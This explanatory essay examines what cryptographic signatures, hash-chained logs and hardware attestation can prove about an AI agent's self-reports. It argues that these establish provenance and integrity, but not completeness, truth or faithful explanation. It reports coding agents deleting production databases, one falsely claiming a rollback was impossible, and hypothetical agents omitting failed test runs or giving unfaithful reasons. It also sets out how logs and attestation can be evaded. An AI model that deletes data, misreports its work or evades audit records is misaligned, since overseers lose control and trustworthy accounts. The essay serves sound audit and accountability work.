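# What cryptographic attestation proves about an AI model's report, and what it does not

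## The separate questions a signed report raises

When a user asks an AI system what it did, why it gave an answer, which model it is or what is going on inside it, its written reply is a self-report. Cryptographic attestation is a family of techniques for attaching checkable evidence to such reports. It includes digital signatures, logs that reveal later edits, and hardware-signed statements of what software a remote machine has loaded. These techniques can establish where a self-report came from and that nobody has changed it since. Readers need other evidence to judge whether the report is complete, whether it is true and whether it gives the real reason behind an answer.

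In an invented example, a coding agent (a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run programs) repairs a fault in a customer's software and signs this report: "I ran the test suite, all 212 tests passed, and I chose patch B because it was the simplest." The customer checks the signature and finds it valid, but several questions remain. Which model wrote the sentence, and on whose machine? Has anyone altered the wording? Did the agent run the suite more than once and leave out a run that failed? Did 212 tests run, and did they all pass? Did the agent choose patch B because it was the simplest, or because a stray comment in the code recommended it?

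### How a model comes to write "because"

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one of the likely fragments, adds it to the text and runs the program again. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it on large collections of text, then training it further toward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The model cannot run a test by itself. A surrounding program, the harness, scans the model's output for requests to use a tool, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model continues. The harness usually writes the log as well.

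Many models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, works out 13 cm by Pythagoras's theorem, then adds the sides to get 30 cm. Written steps can help produce the answer, since each becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. In its chain of thought, the coding agent might compare patches A and B, note that B touches fewer lines, and choose B.

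The agent's remark about simplicity comes out of the same process. The model writes "because it was the simplest" because that is a likely continuation of the text, and no separate mechanism detects and reports the cause of the choice. The explanation may still be correct, since the comparison of the patches may appear a few lines earlier, and training may have made the model's accounts of itself more accurate than guesses. But programmers often give simplicity as their reason, so a model would tend to write the phrase whatever had caused the choice. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that models' explanations of themselves are plausible by default because of how developers train them.

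### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short string of fixed length, computed from a file of any length. Changing "212" to "211" in the file gives a very different hash, and in practice nobody can find two files with the same one. A hash chain is a log in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone later rewrites entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Someone who can also recompute every later entry could hide the change, so careful designs keep a copy of the latest hash with an outside party.

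A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that its holder keeps secret and a public key that the holder gives out. The holder uses the private key to compute the signature from the message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can make it, which cryptographers prove under explicit assumptions. It is imprecise to say that "the agent signed the report", because in practice the harness or the provider's server holds the key and the model only supplies the text.

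Many agent logs lack even this much. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades them on a scale from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. Of the approaches it surveys, only two provide tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

### Five properties that come apart

The customer's questions correspond to five properties.

| Property | Meaning | Question about the agent's report |
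|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Where a piece of data came from: which key, machine, model or program produced it, and when | Did this model, on this provider's server, write the sentence? |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the data since the signer sealed it | Did it read "212" at the moment of signing? |
| Completeness | The record contains every event of the stated kind | Does it cover every run of the suite? |
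| Accuracy | What the report says about the world or the model is true | Did 212 tests run and pass? |
| Faithfulness | A stated explanation matches the factors and steps that in fact produced the output | Did simplicity decide the choice of B? |

Provenance and integrity can both hold for a false sentence. If the agent reports a test run that never happened, the harness still signs the text, and the signature verifies. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, a proposed format for evidence about individual AI decisions, warns that anyone who controls a valid key can issue a well-formed, correctly signed false report. A report can also be false without anyone lying, for example if the agent misread the test output. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, allow for a mistaken signer in their short proof that a signed statement alone cannot establish whether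 it is true. The same limit applies to signed digital credentials in general. According to the *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) from W3C, the web's standards body, the fact that a credential is verifiable "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein".

Conversely, an edit that breaks a report's integrity can make the report more accurate. This would happen if the agent had mistyped the count as 221 and an engineer corrected it to 212 after signing.

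Now suppose the agent runs the suite three times, gets failures in the first two, and logs only the third. Every entry in the log is true and the chain verifies, but the log omits two runs. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a similar case with email. An agent's signed and hash-chained log verifies and lists three messages with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the same account. Zhao notes that financial auditors already test separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. A log can also be complete but wrong, for example if it has an entry for each run but the harness counts skipped tests as passes.

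A record can be judged complete only once someone has defined what counts as an event. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) makes this part of its definition of an accountable agent record. A rule first selects the actions that matter, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the launching of sub-agents. The record must have an entry for every selected action, tied to the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs at the time, and the action's place in the sequence. A promise to log every test run is much weaker than a promise to log every command, because an agent could keep the first promise while leaving out a command that edited a failing test before the reported run.

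Faithfulness differs from the other questions because it concerns how the model produced the output. Suppose the tests pass and B really is the simplest patch, but the model picked B because of the stray comment in the code. Then every checkable fact in the report is true, but the explanation is unfaithful. (Strictly, the report's "because" is also a factual claim, and a false one, but it deserves a separate name because an outsider has to check it by quite different means.) Barez and colleagues describe the same failure in their triangle problem. If the question includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning where the number came from.

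An explanation can also be faithful but mistaken. Suppose the agent miscounts the changed lines and chooses B because it thinks B is the shorter patch. Its explanation, "because it was the simplest", then reports the actual basis of the choice, even though B is not the simplest. Barez and colleagues do not strictly require correct reasoning in a faithful chain of thought, since the model can itself reason badly. A reviewer would much prefer this failure to the previous one, because a faithful account helps the reviewer find the mistake.

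Reading an explanation closely does not show whether it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judges can measure only plausibility, because judges who understood the model well enough to assess faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and prefer to ask how faithful it is for a given model and task. Researchers use indirect tests instead, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

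### Four kinds of self-report

In its sentence, the agent reports an action and a reason. Models also report their identity ("I am version 4 of this model") and their internal states ("I was unsure about patch A"). Checking each kind of report requires a different kind of outside fact.

To check whether an agent took an action, it helps to have a record that the agent does not write, or a trace that the action left in the world. For tests, the machine that runs them could sign the result itself. The in-toto framework for signed statements about software defines a test-result record with fields for the outcome, the configuration and the names of the tests that passed. Rerunning the suite is easier, but it shows only that the tests pass now, not whether the agent ran them earlier. "I ran the tests" also covers several events. Abak distinguishes the decision to act, the delivery of the instruction,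 the execution and the observed effect, because evidence for one does not establish the next.

Sometimes a simple test is enough to check an AI's report. Fortune (2025), citing posts by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, reported that an AI agent he was testing on the coding platform Replit deleted a live company database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was permanently lost. Vanlightly's *Remediation* reports that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

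*AI Identity* (2026) observes that provenance can prove where an agent came from and how its makers built it, but not why it acts as it does. Answering that requires knowing what the agent would have done under different conditions. An investigator can delete the comment that recommends patch B, or pad B until it is the longer patch, and rerun the agent many times to see whether its choice changes. Experiments like this have found that models often fail to mention, in their explanations, an influence that changed their answer.

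A model's statement of its own name is weak evidence of its identity, because the model may be repeating its training data or its instructions. Better evidence would be a hardware-signed hash of the model file, or a statistical comparison of the service's outputs with those of the genuine model. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial services that advertise compatibility with official model interfaces. The auditors found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the access points they tested failed a check of the model's fingerprint. *AEX* proposes that the provider sign each pairing of request and response, but it explicitly does not aim to prove which exact model weights ran or whether hidden instructions were present.

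When a report describes an internal state, it is uncertain even what kind of outside fact could confirm it. Suppose the agent adds that it was "fairly confident" in patch B. A researcher could compare its stated confidence with its success over many patches, but a good match might only mean that the model can recognize a hard problem, as any observer could. To show introspection, meaning that the state itself causes the report, the researcher has to measure or insert a state inside the model and check whether the report changes with it.

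### Self-reports in audits and disputes

According to Jer Crane, founder of the small software company PocketOS, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups on 24 April 2026 with one call to its cloud provider (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). Car rental firms that used the software lost three months of reservations. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent produced what he called, in a passage that Information Age quotes, a "written confession enumerating the specific safety rules it had violated". Futurism cautioned that Crane's account leans heavily on this self-diagnosis and so is not wholly reliable. The cloud provider's records could confirm the deletion, and anyone holding the agent's instructions could check which rules it broke. Those sources would not establish why it broke them,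 and the confession's explanation is only text that the model wrote after the event.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Zhao objects that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim, or who should write them. The lack of a rule about who writes the records matters most when the party that keeps the log is also under suspicion. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) includes the alteration or deletion of logs after an incident among the threats an organization has to plan for.

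Some researchers already use a model's written reasoning as evidence. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's actual computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

Courts have long separated the authenticity of a record from the truth of its contents. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), an article on the US Federal Rules of Evidence, gives the example of a text message reporting that Tammy saw Dan shoot a bank guard. A technician's certificate can establish which phones exchanged the message and when, but Dan can still object to Tammy's story as hearsay. The distinction is not always clear. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, in the Texas Law Review, discusses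 the criticism that the rule for authenticating the output of a process or system conflates authentication with reliability.

Hearsay rules fit AI output badly because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process, as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) notes. Its draft Rule 707 would require a party offering AI output without an expert witness to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. According to the law firm Proskauer, the parent committee sent the draft back for further study in June 2026. Even if adopted, the rule would cover only output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human witness, and an agent's account of its own motives may well not count.

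Jacovi and Goldberg also use a courtroom example for their warning. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation in this case "may be the worst-case scenario".

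## What signatures and hash chains are proved to guarantee

Cryptographers define a secure signature scheme through a game between a signer and an attacker. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) gave the version that became standard. The signer creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one. The attacker may request signatures on any messages, choosing each one after studying the signatures already received. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message that the signer never signed. The scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time wins with more than negligible probability.

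Goldwasser and colleagues justify letting the attacker choose messages by pointing to the notary public, who has to sign more or less whatever documents people bring. A company that signs its model's replies is in much the same position. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a draft proposal for signing models and their outputs, acknowledges that anyone with access to such a service can obtain signed outputs for arbitrary inputs. A user could tell the coding agent to write "I ran the test suite and all 212 tests passed", and the service would sign the reply. This is not a forgery under the definition, because the signer did sign the message. Sharif's design also signs a hash of the user's request, so a reader who has the request can see that the user dictated the sentence.

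Under this definition, an attacker also wins by forging a signature on a random or nonsensical message. Some early schemes fail this test, because an attacker can pick a random number as the "signature", run the public check on it and obtain a message that it fits. The original RSA scheme also lets attackers forge a signature on a message of their choice, because the signature of a product is the product of the signatures. An attacker who wants a signature on M can request signatures on two harmless-looking numbers whose product is M, then multiply the results. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their own scheme resists every such attack as long as factoring large numbers is hard, because any method of forging would give a method of factoring. The proof holds for any set of messages, whether or not they are true.

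Logs also depend on the collision resistance of hash functions, which Haber and Stornetta define formally in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different strings with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, since there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many hashes. SHA-256, the function used in most current designs, has 256-bit outputs, so a general search for a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Confidence in a practical hash function comes mainly from failed attempts to break it, and that confidence can be misplaced. Haber and Stornetta cited Ronald Rivest's MD4 as a function that seemed reasonably secure, but cryptanalysts found collisions in it within a few years.

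Most systems hash a record and sign the hash, so a false record can get through only if one of the two properties fails. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* states this as a bound for a service that signs a record R of a computer experiment:

`Pr[a record R′ other than R passes verification] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash`

Here ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature and ε_hash the chance of finding a collision. If R′ passes, either the signer never signed its hash, so someone forged a signature, or its hash matches that of R, so someone found a collision. The paper concludes that a false record can pass verification only if someone breaks the signature or the hash, which is correct if "false" means "different from what the recording software observed". But it also describes a script that does no real work and prints plausible results. The recording software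 copies the printout exactly, and the signature on it is valid. The paper proposes comparing the claimed work with the machine's measured activity, which would catch the cruder fakes.

### A chain of three entries

Suppose the harness of the coding agent keeps this log:

- e₁: "10:02 applied patch B"
- e₂: "10:05 ran test suite: 209 passed, 3 failed"
- e₃: "10:11 ran test suite: 212 passed"

The harness starts from a fixed value h₀, such as a row of zeros, and computes one hash per entry. The symbol || means joining two strings end to end.

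`h₁ = H(h₀ || e₁)`
`h₂ = H(h₁ || e₂)`
`h₃ = H(h₂ || e₃)`

The harness then signs h₃. To verify the log, the customer recomputes the three hashes from the entries and checks the signature on h₃.

If an engineer later changes e₂ to an entry e₂′ that reads "212 passed", verification fails unless the engineer has found a collision. If the new hash h₂′ differs from h₂, the final hash can stay the same only if H(h₂′ || e₃) = H(h₂ || e₃), which is a collision. If h₂′ equals h₂, then H(h₁ || e₂′) = H(h₁ || e₂), which is also a collision. The same argument works for a chain of any length, so one signature on the last hash protects every earlier entry.

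The argument applies only to entries that the harness has hashed. If the harness never records the failing run, e₂, it computes h₁ from e₁ and the next hash from e₃, then signs the result. The customer computes the same values, and the signature is valid. Numbering the entries would not reveal the omission, because the harness would number e₁ and e₃ as 1 and 2.

| What happens | Entries in the log | Does it verify? |
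|---|---|---|
| An engineer edits the second entry after signing | e₁, altered e₂, e₃ | No |
| The harness leaves out the failing run | e₁, e₃ | Yes |
| The harness records a passing run that never took place | e₁, invented entry, e₃ | Yes |
| The harness alters e₂, recomputes the hashes and signs again | e₁, altered e₂, e₃ | Yes, unless someone kept the old h₃ |

The middle two rows follow directly from the construction. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) measures the difference between integrity and completeness in a system that seals records of agent runs. Verification rejected all three kinds of tampering tested. Yet across ten scenarios, the sealed records covered on average only 65% of the kinds of evidence each scenario called for, because the system does not yet capture some categories of event. The paper also warns that whoever holds the key can sign a false record and no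 later check will detect it.

Designers can make it harder to omit events from a log. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* presents K-Veritas, a tool that uses a hook on the agent's tool calls to write each log entry before the action takes effect. It also registers every experimental run, including failed ones, with an outside service when the run ends, so the final record includes the number of runs. The paper acknowledges that K-Veritas does not cover runs a researcher makes outside it. This kind of completeness comes from controlling every route by which the agent can act, and the hash chain only preserves the resulting record.

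### Outside timestamps, trees and witnesses

The owner of a log can rewrite it and sign it again unless someone else holds an earlier hash. Haber and Stornetta encountered this problem while working out how to date digital documents. A bound laboratory notebook could establish an inventor's priority because removing or altering a page leaves physical traces, but changing a digital file leaves none. In their scheme, a client sends the hash of a document to a time-stamping service, which adds the date and signs the result. They point out that neither the hash nor the signature stops a dishonest service from signing a false date.

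Haber and Stornetta linked the time-stamp certificates. Each one includes details of the previous request and a hash of the linking information before it. The service cannot later insert a back-dated document, because other clients already hold the certificates issued just after that date. It cannot post-date a document either, because it does not yet have the requests that will arrive just before the later date. In their analysis, the remaining attack is to fabricate a chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Publishing a hash widely makes this much harder. Surety has used the scheme since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs of its then-current hash in the New York Times in 2018.

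Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme that needs no central service. The document's hash seeds a random choice of k other users, each of whom signs the hash with the current time. A cheat has to keep altering the document until the hash selects only accomplices. If a fraction ε of users would cheat, this takes about (1/ε)ᵏ attempts. Even if 90% of users were corrupt, a cheat would need more than 10⁴⁵ attempts if the scheme required 1,000 signatures.

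Even when everyone is honest, a timestamp shows only that a document existed by the stated time, and the document could have been written long before. A stamp of 10:12 on the agent's log would show that the sentence "10:05 ran test suite" existed by 10:12, but not that anything ran at 10:05.

Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* and its journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), describe a log for a machine that an attacker may later take over. The log combines a hash chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. The machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the entry, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. Because the hash is hard to reverse, an attacker who seizes the machine and finds the current key cannot recover earlier ones. A trusted machine that knows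 the starting key can recompute the whole sequence and detect any change to entries written before the takeover.

Schneier and Kelsey say that once an attacker controls the machine, it will write whatever the attacker wants, so their guarantee covers only the entries made before the takeover. This is useful to a company that trusts its server now but fears a later break-in. It does much less for a customer who suspects the company itself, because the company controls the harness from the first entry.

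Long chains are also slow to check. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain, the owner must supply every later link. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that a short proof is enough. With four entries, the owner computes their hashes a, b, c and d, then H(a || b) and H(c || d), then hashes those two results together to get the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the owner supplies the entry, d and H(a || b). The checker computes c from the entry, then H(c || d), then the root, and compares the result with the signed root. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof.

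Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a hash tree for growing logs. For a log of 80 million events, a hash chain could require an 800 MB proof that an event was present, while the tree's proof took 3 KB. The tree also allows short proofs that a new root extends an old one with all earlier events unchanged. Crosby and Wallach don't trust the log's owner, but they assume at least one honest auditor, and they stress that nobody will discover tampering in a log that nobody examines. A malicious client can also insert garbage, as they note, and the tree then protects it like any other entry.

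An owner can still keep two logs. The provider might show the customer all three of the agent's entries and show a regulator only e₁ and e₃. Each log would have a valid signed root, and its proofs would all verify. The customer and the regulator have to compare roots to detect this split view. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors share the signed roots with each other, or that the owner publish each root where everyone will see the same one. Alternatively, outside parties called witnesses can co-sign each root, but only after checking that it extends the last root they co-signed. If readers accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed, the owner needs accomplices among the witnesses to maintain two logs.

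The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that tell a browser which key belongs to which website. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification from the IETF, the internet's main technical standards body, acknowledges that a log can evade the system's auditing by showing different views to different clients. It leaves the remedies to other documents and meanwhile treats each log as a trusted third party. The logs let interested parties find false certificates but, as the IETF also notes, do not prevent an authority from issuing them. For example, a bank can search the logs for its own name and recognize a certificate it never requested.

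The system depends on the bank, which can recognize false entries because it knows which certificates are its own. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the approach to signed statements in any supply chain, and AI providers could publish their agents' reports in such a log. But a reader would need some independent knowledge of the test run to recognize that a report of "212 tests passed" was false. It is hard to think of anyone who could check "I chose patch B because it was the simplest" the way the bank can check entries about its own certificates.

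### AEX: signing a model's replies

AEX, Guan's proposed extension for model services, applies signatures and hash chains to single exchanges. The client asks for an attestation and can mark it as required, so that the service must return an error rather than omit it. The client may also include a nonce, a random value used once, which helps it detect when someone replays an old reply.

Both sides then compute a request commitment. They put the request into a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference, add the nonce, and hash the result with SHA-256. The client can bind the whole request or only certain fields. If it lists fields that must be covered, the commitment also records which of them were absent, so a middleman cannot insert one without causing a mismatch.

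Many services stream a reply in small pieces, or chunks, as the model produces it. AEX chains the chunks. If r is the request commitment and C_i is the i-th chunk in standard form, then, leaving out some fixed labels, the rules are:

`chain_0 = SHA-256(r || e)`
`H_i = SHA-256(i || C_i)`
`chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i-1) || H_i)`

If the service declares a commitment to the request as the service actually ran it, e is that commitment; otherwise, e equals r. After the last chunk, the service signs the final chain value together with the request commitment. The client recomputes both from the request it sent and the chunks it received.

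Suppose the coding agent replies in three chunks: "Not all", " 212 tests", " passed". If a middleman drops the first chunk, the client receives " 212 tests passed", but the remaining chunks have different positions, so the chain gives a different final value. Inserting, changing or reordering chunks also changes the final value. The client can also detect a reply that was cut short. If the agent writes "All 212 tests passed" and then "after I deleted the ones that failed", a middleman who cuts the stream after the first part also cuts off the final signature. Services can sign checkpoints during the stream so that the client can distinguish an interrupted reply with a verified beginning from a stream with no verified part.

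AEX also allows for intermediaries that legitimately alter text, such as a company gateway that removes personal data from replies. Each trusted intermediary signs a receipt linking the version it received to the version it passed on. The receipts show who made the changes, but the client may be unable to see the original. In the example above, a trusted gateway could remove the clause about the deleted tests and sign a receipt, and the client would receive a badly misleading reply that was still fully verified.

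Guan excludes this case explicitly. The list of non-goals states that AEX does not prove that:

- the reply is true;
- no hidden prompt, document retrieval or policy system shaped the reply;
- particular model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or particular hardware produced it;
- the client can see every intermediate version of a reply that trusted parties altered;
- those alterations were correct, reasonable or minimal.

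AEX does not replace hardware attestation or statistical tests of a model's identity. If the signer is dishonest, the attestation proves only that this signer signed the exchange. A provider could add a hidden instruction such as "always report that the tests passed", omit it from any declared request, and still issue attestations that pass verification.

In Guan's AEX prototype, checking an ordinary reply took a median of about half a millisecond. The prototype ran on one machine with a simulated model, so the figure is not evidence of how AEX would perform in a live service.

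### From "K says P" to P

*A Logic of Authentication* (Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham, 1989) gives formal rules for what a computer may conclude from a signed message. If the receiver believes that a key belongs to Bob and sees a message signed with it, the receiver may conclude that Bob once said the message. If the message is also fresh, meaning it is not a replay, the receiver may conclude that Bob currently believes it. To believe the message itself, the receiver also needs the premise that Bob has jurisdiction over the matter, written "Bob controls X". A typical example is a server that other machines trust to hand out encryption keys.

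The middle step assumes that senders believe what they send, which is an awkward assumption to make about a language model. A later system avoids it. In *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993), Abadi, Burrows, Butler Lampson and Gordon Plotkin work directly with "A says s" and define "A controls s" as shorthand for "if A says s, then s". With K for the signing key and P for the signed statement, the reasoning becomes:

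1. The signature on P verifies under K, so K says P.
2. K speaks for the provider, so the provider says P.
3. The provider controls P, so P.

Unforgeability supports only the first step. The second depends on how the reader obtained the key. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) is a draft format for signed records of whether a service let a request through to a model. It requires the reader to get the key separately from the receipt. The reader can use a key that arrives inside the receipt to check that the receipt is intact, but anyone could have made both. On the third step, Chueayen notes that the signer chooses the timestamp, so the signature shows what time the signer stated, not when the signing took place. The signature likewise shows only which model the signer named. Chueayen writes that a reader can find out whether the issuer left out a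 decision only by comparing the receipts with a record that the issuer does not produce.

A signer may be an authority on some statements but not others. Sharif's draft includes a sample attestation for a training set of 15 million documents, with the field "all_licensed" set to true. A signature makes the company answerable for that claim, but it doesn't establish that the company is an authority on the documents' copyright status.

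C2PA, a standard for attaching signed histories to photographs, video and other media, has the same limit. A C2PA record might state which camera took a picture and which program edited it. The specification explicitly excludes judging whether such information is true. Software that follows it checks whether the information belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free of tampering, so a photograph of a staged scene can pass every check.

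The SolarWinds attack shows what can happen when people assume the third step. Attackers got into the system that the American company used to build its Orion network-management software and replaced a source file during the build, which added a backdoor (a hidden means of remote access). SolarWinds then signed the updates as usual, and in 2020, by its estimate, up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The valid signature was good evidence that SolarWinds had released the update. Customers also relied on it as evidence that the update was safe to run, but SolarWinds could not vouch for that because it did not know about the backdoor. Storing the signing key in protected hardware would have made no difference, because the attackers never needed to take the key.

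For the coding agent, the harness holds the key, so the reasoning needs an extra step. The harness is a reasonable authority on whether the model wrote "all 212 tests passed", because it received the text directly, provided that nobody has tampered with the harness. To conclude that the tests passed, the reader must also assume that the model is an authority on whether they did.

That assumption is harmless for some statements. If a company's rules treat the agent's message "approve patch B" as the approval, writing the message makes it true that the agent approved the patch. An instrument can also be a reliable source for a narrow range of facts. If its code is correct, which engineers can inspect, a test runner that counts passes and signs the total is a good source for that number, but not for whether the tests were any good.

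Neither justification applies to "because it was the simplest". Writing the phrase does not make simplicity the cause of the choice, and the model has nothing like the test runner's counter to record the cause. People usually trust what others say about their own pains and intentions, but before trusting a model in the same way, we would want evidence that its internal states cause its reports about them.

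The remaining option is a track record, which researchers can build by putting a model through many decisions whose causes they have arranged and counting how often it reports the cause correctly. A good score would support a weaker premise than "controls", namely that when this model gives a reason of this kind under conditions like those of the test, the reason is probably right. Signatures can help in applying such a result, because a score belongs to a particular version of a model and the reader needs to know that the same version wrote the new report. A signed model name shows only what the signer claimed, so the reader also needs evidence of what the machine loaded.

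## Remote attestation and the attacks on it

A provider can publish the hash of one model and run another. Remote attestation guards against this by having the machine's processor hash the software it loads at startup and sign the result with a key that the machine's owner should be unable to extract. A remote customer can then check what the machine loaded without having to trust the owner's account.

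Cloud companies do this with trusted execution environments (TEEs), areas of a machine that the hardware isolates from everyone else with access to the machine, including its operator. For AI services, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that manages them, can normally read their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory and aim to keep the hypervisor out.

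### Roles and steps

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, give standard names to the parties. If the coding agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, the roles might fall like this:

| Role | Task | In the coding agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own state | The provider's server |
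| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and keys | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the measurements that approved software should give | The provider, or an auditor who has built the software from source |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result | A checking service, or a program on the customer's computer |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The customer |

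When the virtual machine starts, the hardware hashes its initial contents to produce the launch measurement. Later the verifier sends a nonce. The attester returns evidence containing the nonce and the measurement, signed with a key that the chip maker has certified. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates behind it, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the reference values. The relying party then receives the attestation result and applies its own policy. A customer might send source code only to a server that passes, and a model's developer might release the key to encrypted weights only to such a server.

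A launch measurement may cover only the first software to run, so each layer measures the next before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which measures the operating system's kernel. The kernel could then measure an application. Normally no layer measures itself, which is the main difference from a model stating its own name. The bottom layer has no layer beneath it to measure it, so everyone has to rely on the manufacturer's endorsement.

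One organization can hold several roles. If the provider also runs the verifier, the customer receives only a signed statement from the provider that its own server passed.

### One reply, from prompt to signature

Language models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting the main processor alone would leave the prompt and the weights exposed. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe a system that joins an Intel TDX virtual machine to an NVIDIA H200 GPU in confidential mode. In a system of this kind, the coding agent's reply would take roughly the following route:

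1. The virtual machine boots. Intel's TDX module, the trusted firmware that manages confidential virtual machines, records the launch measurement.
2. The virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a report on its firmware, signed with a key that it created at boot and certified with an identity key embedded in the chip. Software in the virtual machine checks the certificates, makes sure that NVIDIA has not revoked them, and compares the report with NVIDIA's reference measurements.
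3. The virtual machine asks the TDX module for a report on itself. A separate protected program on the server, the quoting enclave, signs this report for the verifier. Only after both checks succeed does the system release secrets such as decryption keys.
4. The customer's request arrives over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The main processor and the GPU have agreed on a shared key, and they encrypt what they send each other.
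5. The model generates the reply on the GPU, and the virtual machine sends it back, perhaps with a signed receipt.

The tests themselves may run on another machine entirely, in which case none of these steps covers them.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at startup. The evidence may therefore describe the state of the machine long before it generated the reply.

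Encryption between the processors slows the system down. Schambach and colleagues measured a throughput overhead of 35% to 63% for a small Llama model on the H200, worst when the server handled one request at a time. On NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found overheads of about 1–3% in a well-configured system, 30–40% with stock software and 10–13% in training. They attribute the slowdown to communication: each piece of work takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit to the GPU, so software that bundles many pieces into one submission avoids most of the delay. NVIDIA reports throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on its B300 system. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, but both tests compared the same setup with protection on and off. For a provider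 with recent hardware, speed is no longer a strong reason to go without attestation.

### What a good result establishes

If the result is good and nobody has tampered with the hardware, the customer knows that a genuine chip started a virtual machine with this measurement, and that the signature is newer than the nonce. If the measurement matches a published build, the customer also knows which software started. This rules out some serious deceptions, such as a harness secretly rewritten to turn "209 passed" into "212 passed". Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "(for some value of 'good')", and here "good" means that the measurement matches a list of hashes.

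Approved software can have flaws. In August 2026, Intel (2026) announced firmware updates for high-severity flaws in some versions of the TDX module itself. Software that works as designed can also expose data. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud software, can open a session inside a running confidential virtual machine and read sensitive data. The launch measurement would not reveal this, because the machine did boot the expected software. Their own system measures the application separately and gives secrets only to that application.

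Software usually loads the model's weights after launch, so the customer depends on measured software to hash the weights file and report the value correctly. A matching hash shows that the file is the same as the reference file, but not what the model learned in training. If a model learned to report success regardless of the test results, every copy of it will still have the same approved hash. The hash is most useful when somebody has already tested that exact file.

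An attested machine can process false inputs just as it does true ones. For example, a test runner outside the virtual machine could send back "212 passed" without running any tests. The agent would probably repeat that result, and the report would then be false even though it came from genuine hardware running approved software.

### The Attested Inference Receipt

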